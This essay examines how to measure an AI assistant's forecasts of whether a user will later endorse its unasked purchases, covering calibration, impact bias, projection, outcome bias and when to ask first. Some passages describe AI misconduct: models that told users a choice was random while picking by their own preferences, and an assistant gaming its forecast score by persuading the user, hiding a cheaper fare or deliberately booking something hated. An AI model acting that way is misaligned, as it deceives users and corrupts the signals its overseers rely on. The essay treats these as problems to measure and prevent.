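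The assistant can't improve its expected Brier score, where lower is better, by exaggerating its confidence. If the true chance that the person will endorse the outcome is *q* and the assistant predicts *p*, its expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. This holds only if the assistant can't influence the person's answer.

### What to compare the score with

A score of 0.12 means little until it is compared with the scores of simpler methods. The easiest comparison is with always predicting the base rate, the share of earlier actions that Ruth endorsed. Like kappa in the surrogate studies, this comparison prevents an agent from getting credit for knowing only what usually happens. If Ruth endorses 99 actions in 100, always predicting 99% scores about 0.01, so an agent that scores 0.02 is doing worse than the base rate.

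Comparing the assistant's forecasts with Ruth's own is a harder test. Each month, a researcher could describe several possible actions to her and ask how likely she would be to endorse them afterwards. The assistant can't ask her this before each purchase, because it would then no longer be buying without asking. When the assistant later takes one of the actions the researcher described, the researcher can compare both forecasts with her verdict. The assistant should rely on what she says if she predicts better than it does. If she predicts worse, the assistant has learned something about her reactions that she doesn't know.

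Ruth's consistency limits how accurately anyone can predict her answers. Suppose a researcher asks her about the same purchase twice, a few weeks apart, and she says yes with probability *q* each time. Her two answers will differ with probability 2q(1 − q). A forecaster who knows *q* exactly will still have an expected Brier score of q(1 − q), half the probability that her answers differ. So if Ruth contradicts herself about 10% of her assistant's actions, the best achievable score is about 0.05. An assistant that scores 0.12 when predicting the base rate would score 0.16 has made a little over a third of the possible improvement.

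This calculation assumes that the two answers are independent. If Ruth remembers what she said the first time, she will seem more consistent than she is. If something changes her mind in between, she will seem less consistent than she is.

Researchers who simulate people's choices already use this kind of ceiling. For *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), participants repeated the same 17 tasks later, so the AI's accuracy could be compared with their own consistency. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) cites digital twins with 71.7% accuracy, or 87.7% of the human benchmark, which means people matched their own earlier answers about 82% of the time. The figure for later endorsement could be higher or lower, because judging a trip is different from repeating a survey task.

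### How well agents forecast their own success

The closest existing test is in programming. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 100 difficult tasks and asked other agents, built on the same models, how likely each attempt was to succeed. Automated tests of the code then determined whether it had. The table shows the agents' forecasts after they reviewed the finished work. The last column, calculated from the success rates, shows the score for giving the success rate as the forecast every time.

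| Model | Average forecast | Actual success | Brier score | Score for the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.65 | 0.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.36 | 0.20 |

All three agents would have done better by saying 50% every time, which would have scored 0.25. When the researchers told them to look for bugs before giving a probability, their scores improved to 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26, which are still worse than 0.25.

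A standard statistical correction, which adjusts stated probabilities to match observed success rates, reduced GPT's average calibration error from 42 percentage points to 1. But the correction couldn't make GPT better at telling successful attempts from failed ones. Given one of each, GPT would have assigned the successful attempt a higher probability only about 58% of the time. Its corrected estimates would therefore be close to 35% for most tasks.

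The agents were slightly better at telling successes from failures before the work began than after reviewing it, although the differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution makes the reviewer too confident. If so, that is another reason to record Ruth's forecast before the assistant has found a flight and written a plausible explanation of why it suits her.

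These models are no longer the latest, and work can pass a test without pleasing the user. But *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found the same overconfidence outside code review, in agents deciding whether to ask the user for clarification. It concluded that the agents' confidence scores can rank cases but need recalibrating before they are used as probabilities.

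Training may help too. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes training an agent's stated confidence on whether its attempts eventually succeeded, which made weak agents' confidence a reliable early signal. The training already recorded each success and failure, so it needed no extra labeling. Labels for later endorsement are much harder to collect, because someone has to wait until after the wedding and ask Ruth.

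### Testing for impact bias

A Brier score can show that forecasts are poor, but not why. To test for impact bias, researchers should also have the agent predict how strongly users will feel about an event at several delays after it happens. They then ask the users who experienced it how strongly they feel at each delay, and subtract the reported intensity from the predicted intensity. Suppose a group of travellers each lose a £200 fare and rate how bad they feel about it from 0 to 10, with these average results.

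| | Next day | After a week | After a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's forecast | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Travellers' reports | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Forecast minus report | 0 | 2 | 3 |

If an agent predicts the person's first reaction correctly but expects it to last too long, a researcher who asks the person only the next day would find no bias. Pleasant and unpleasant events need separate averages, because an agent that overestimates distress and underestimates pleasure could appear unbiased in a combined average.

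The travellers should make the same forecasts about themselves before anything goes wrong. If they also expected a 5 after a month, the agent may have learned how people expect to feel rather than how they actually feel. This is a risk for a language model because its training text contains many examples of both. Pollmann and Finkenauer found the same pattern in people.

### Testing for projection

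A test for projection changes the preferences attributed to the agent and keeps everything about the user the same. A tester might tell one copy of Ruth's assistant that it dislikes interruptions, and another that it dislikes anyone spending money without permission. Both copies read the same file about Ruth and estimate the chance that she will endorse the purchase. If the first says 85% and the second says 60%, the 25-point difference comes from the preferences the tester gave them.

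In *People will agree what I think*, Choi, Hong and Kim (2024) used a similar design on four models from 2023 and 2024. Each model played a student who had made a choice, such as whether to write a term paper alone or in a group, and estimated how many people would agree. Claude 3 Opus estimated that 60% would prefer to work alone when its character had chosen to, and 40% when its character had chosen the group. Across the four models and four stories, this gap ranged from 0 to 40.5 points. Asking for more reasoning often narrowed the gap, but not reliably.

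Dawes's argument could justify some of that shift, because a student's own choice is evidence about other students. An assistant's invented dislike of interruptions is no evidence about Ruth, so it shouldn't change the forecast for her at all.

Researchers need a further check because almost anything in a prompt can sway a model. They could attribute the same preference to a stranger who has nothing to do with the trip. If the forecast changes by the same amount, the assistant is reacting to the words in the prompt rather than projecting.

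*Language Models Predict Empathy Gaps Between Social In-groups and Out-groups* (Hou, Daumé and Rudinger, 2025) gave models an identity and asked them to rate the intensity of someone's emotion. The ratings were higher when the person shared the model's assigned race, nationality or religion. A developer could use the same method to check whether an assistant predicts that some users will mind a surprise charge less than others.

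Invented preferences may have less influence than the ones a model already has. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, asked models which leisure activities they preferred, then separately asked them to choose at random between two activities for a user. The GPT and Gemini models and some Claude models tended to choose the activities they preferred, even when they could have used a clock to randomize. They mostly told the user that the choice was random.

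These were choices rather than forecasts of anyone's reaction, but a developer could adapt the test by asking an assistant which kinds of flight it prefers and checking whether it overestimates how often users will endorse those flights.

### Reactions to actions the agent didn't take

An assistant that buys only when it is confident will never learn how Ruth would have reacted to the purchases it was unsure about. Its record may look excellent because it includes only the easy cases.

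Developers can fix this by having the assistant act in a random sample of the cases where it would normally ask. Suppose an assistant is confident enough to act in 300 cases, and users endorse 285 of those actions. In another 200 cases it would normally ask, but it acts in a random 20 of them, and users endorse 12. Each of the 20 represents ten cases, so users would probably have endorsed about 120 of the 200. The estimated endorsement rate is then 405 out of 500, or 81%. Counting only the actions taken would give 297 out of 320, or 93%.

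Users would have to agree in advance to let an agent act at random to improve a data set. The method is suitable only for cheap actions that users can undo, so it should not be used to buy non-refundable tickets, for example.

The follow-up should also cover cases where the assistant waited. If Ruth pays £300 on Wednesday without knowing that the fare was £200 the night before, she has no reason to object. Someone has to tell her about the cheaper fare before asking whether the assistant was right to wait.

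### People who don't reply

Suppose 60 of 100 users answer the follow-up and 54 of them endorse what the assistant did. That is 90% of those who replied, but the rate among all 100 could be anywhere from 54% to 94%. Users who gave up on the assistant may be the least likely to reply.

The developer can narrow this range by paying a random ten of the 40 missing users to answer. If five of them endorse the action, the best estimate is that 20 of the 40 would, which makes the overall rate about 74%. An estimate from ten answers is still rough, but it is much better than assuming that the missing users resemble those who answered.

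Simulated users can fill the gaps more cheaply but much less reliably. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared 2,124 conversations that people had with AI assistants with 1,856 by simulated users. The two groups differed in the feedback they gave and how well they noticed false statements, among other things. A simulated Ruth might therefore forgive or overlook a bad booking.

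### Good decisions with bad results

Ruth's verdict may depend on luck. In one case from Jonathan Baron and John Hershey's *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), people read about a doctor who went ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. They rated the decision better if they learned that the patient had survived than if he had died, although the doctor had known the same facts in both versions.

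Suppose there is a 90% chance that the wedding will go ahead. Ruth has a 95% chance of endorsing the purchase if it does and a 40% chance if her cousin postpones the wedding. The correct forecast is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 40%, or 89.5%. An assistant predicting her verdict has to include her outcome bias, because it will affect what she says.

To learn whether the assistant decided well, a developer should remove the bias instead. A judge who doesn't know about the postponement can rate the decision using only what the assistant knew at eleven on Tuesday. The developer can also ask Ruth separately how the trip went and whether buying was sensible at the time, although she may find it hard to ignore the lost £200.

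When a developer scores many forecasts, luck averages out only if it affects each forecast independently. An airline strike could ruin 30 trips on the same day, and that one unlucky event would look like 30 separate mistakes. The developer should therefore group such cases when estimating how certain the results are.

### Agents that influence the answer

After an assistant forecasts a 95% chance that Ruth will endorse the outcome, it can make the forecast more accurate by persuading her to endorse it. It might send her a cheerful message about the money she saved, or not tell her about a later flight at the same price. Liang and colleagues addressed the same problem in training by separating the outcome from the chatbot's account of it.

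A follow-up can show Ruth a factual record of her request, the alternatives and what the assistant did before asking her anything. To measure how much the assistant's messages affect endorsement, a developer could send them to a random half of users and give the rest only the record. If endorsement is 90% in the first group and 75% in the second, the messages raised it by about 15 points.

Rewarding an assistant only for accurate forecasts is dangerous, because it can get a perfect Brier score by predicting a 0% chance that the user will endorse a booking and then booking something the user hates. Developers should use the score to decide how far to trust the assistant's forecasts, and judge its actions by their results for the user.

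### When to ask first

Checked forecasts can help an assistant decide when to interrupt. Suppose Ruth is still awake on Tuesday night, so it can reach her before the fare rises. Reading and answering a message costs her the equivalent of £2, and a purchase she regrets costs her the equivalent of £100. Let *q* be the probability that she won't regret the purchase. Buying without asking then costs (1 − q) × £100 on average. Asking costs £2 and, if her answer is reliable, prevents the regret. The assistant should act unasked only if

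(1 − q) × 100 < 2, so q > 98%

More generally, if asking costs *c* and a regretted action costs *L*, it should act only when *q* is above 1 − c/L.

| Situation | Cost of asking | Cost of a regretted purchase | Act unasked above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth is awake | £2 | £100 | 98% |
| Ruth is awake, but the assistant overrates her regret | £2 | £300 | 99.3% |
| Ruth is asleep and hates being woken | £20 | £100 | 80% |
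| Ruth is awake and can cancel the ticket with £5 of trouble | £2 | £5 | 60% |

Impact bias makes the assistant ask too often, but the harm is small. If the true chance of no regret is 99%, buying costs £1 on average and asking costs £2, so an unnecessary question wastes £1. Overconfidence costs more. If the assistant predicts a 99% chance of no regret but Ruth regrets one purchase in ten, it will buy at an average cost of £10 when asking would have cost £2. A developer with limited time should therefore fix calibration before correcting exaggerated predictions of regret.

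It is also hard to show that an assistant deserves 98% confidence. If Ruth regrets 2% of purchases, she has a 13% chance of regretting none of the first 100. It takes about 150 purchases without a regret to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 2%, and about 450 for the stricter threshold of 99.3%. Ruth won't buy that many flights. A developer can combine users' results, but a 2% average could mean that 19 users in 20 regret nothing and the twentieth regrets 40% of purchases. An assistant without a long record should usually ask before making an expensive booking.

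Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) developed a more general version of this rule in *Value of Information*. Before asking a question, the agent estimates how much each possible answer would improve its decision, averages those improvements, and asks only if the average outweighs the burden on the user. In one test, the agent saw five of a user's earlier flight choices and had to predict which of three new flights the user would prefer.

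The rule matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of the 20 conditions tested, even though the researchers had tuned the alternatives to each task. It did worse in a guessing game when the penalty for each question was very high, because it lost points by asking while an agent that asked nothing scored zero. The rule also depends on the model's own probabilities, which were reasonably calibrated for guessing animals but less so for medical diagnosis.

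In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) compared asking first with acting and letting the user correct the result, and found that asking first often brought no benefit when corrections were easy. In household tasks where the agent had to avoid mistakes in advance, their agent satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model specially trained to ask, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. However, the users were simulated, so they couldn't resent a charge on their cards as a real person might. If the assistant made a purchase Ruth didn't want, a refund would return her money, but she would still object to the assistant having spent it.

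In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) report that people are more likely to ask for clarification when a mistake would be serious. They explain this by expected regret, meaning how much a person stands to lose by acting now instead of with full information. In an experiment, 120 participants rated how likely they were to ask before following an instruction, such as fetching a pot from one of several cabinets. Having two possible cabinets instead of one raised the rating by about 20 points out of 100, but a third cabinet added almost nothing. If users expect the same of an assistant, Ruth may think it should have asked whenever there was any real doubt, even if the arithmetic favoured buying.

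### Making questions cheaper

The £2 combines several costs. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) separates the interruption, the time it takes to answer, and the delay while the agent waits. In the paper, the agent can also look for the answer itself. Suppose there is a 50% chance that Ruth's emails show whether she has already arranged a lift to Lisbon, and a search finds that message 80% of the time if it exists. The first search has a 40% chance of success. If it fails, the message probably isn't there, and a second search has only a 13% chance of success. After that, the assistant should usually stop looking and ask.

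Wang and colleagues also show that an agent with other work to do may be better off asking early, because it can keep working while it waits. In their simulations, a method that considered all the pending questions together reduced total costs by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three standard rules. If Ruth's assistant had asked her at eight o'clock how much it could spend without checking, it could have compared hotels until she replied, and it wouldn't have needed to wake her at eleven.

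### When the answer is unreliable

These calculations all assume that Ruth's answer is right. Wang and colleagues explicitly make the same assumption, which is reasonable when an agent asks which time zone a report should use. But when an assistant asks Ruth whether she wants a dawn flight, her answer is also a prediction of how she will feel about it later. She may agree to the flight and be miserable at the wedding, or refuse it and regret paying £300.

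*CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) gives a rule for unreliable answers in a different setting, where an agent has to decide whether a user's preferences have really changed. Asking is worthwhile if its cost, as a fraction of the cost of a mistake, plus the error rate of the answer is less than the error rate without asking. Suppose Ruth later regrets 5% of the purchases she approves. Asking then has an expected cost of £2 plus 5% of £100, or £7, so the assistant should act without asking when it puts the chance of her endorsement above 93%, instead of 98%.

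That probably lowers the threshold too far, because being asked matters in itself. If £40 of the £100 cost of a mistake is Ruth's resentment at not being consulted, a mistake she approved costs only £60. Asking then costs £2 plus 5% of £60, which is £5 in total, and the threshold is 95%.

An assistant might try to correct Ruth's answers for their likely errors. De Peuter and Kaski (2022), in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, built an assistant that estimates a person's biases as well as her goals. They cite earlier work showing that behaviour alone can't always separate the two. If Ruth refuses the dawn flight, the assistant can't tell from that alone whether she hates early mornings or is overestimating how tired she will be. In their main design, the assistant therefore only gives advice and leaves the decision to the person. Ruth's assistant could likewise advise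 her and then accept her answer.

The developer can use the same follow-ups to measure how reliable Ruth's answers are by also asking about purchases she approved. The share she regrets then replaces the guess of 5%. She may judge hotels very well but early flights poorly, in which case the assistant should use a different threshold for each.
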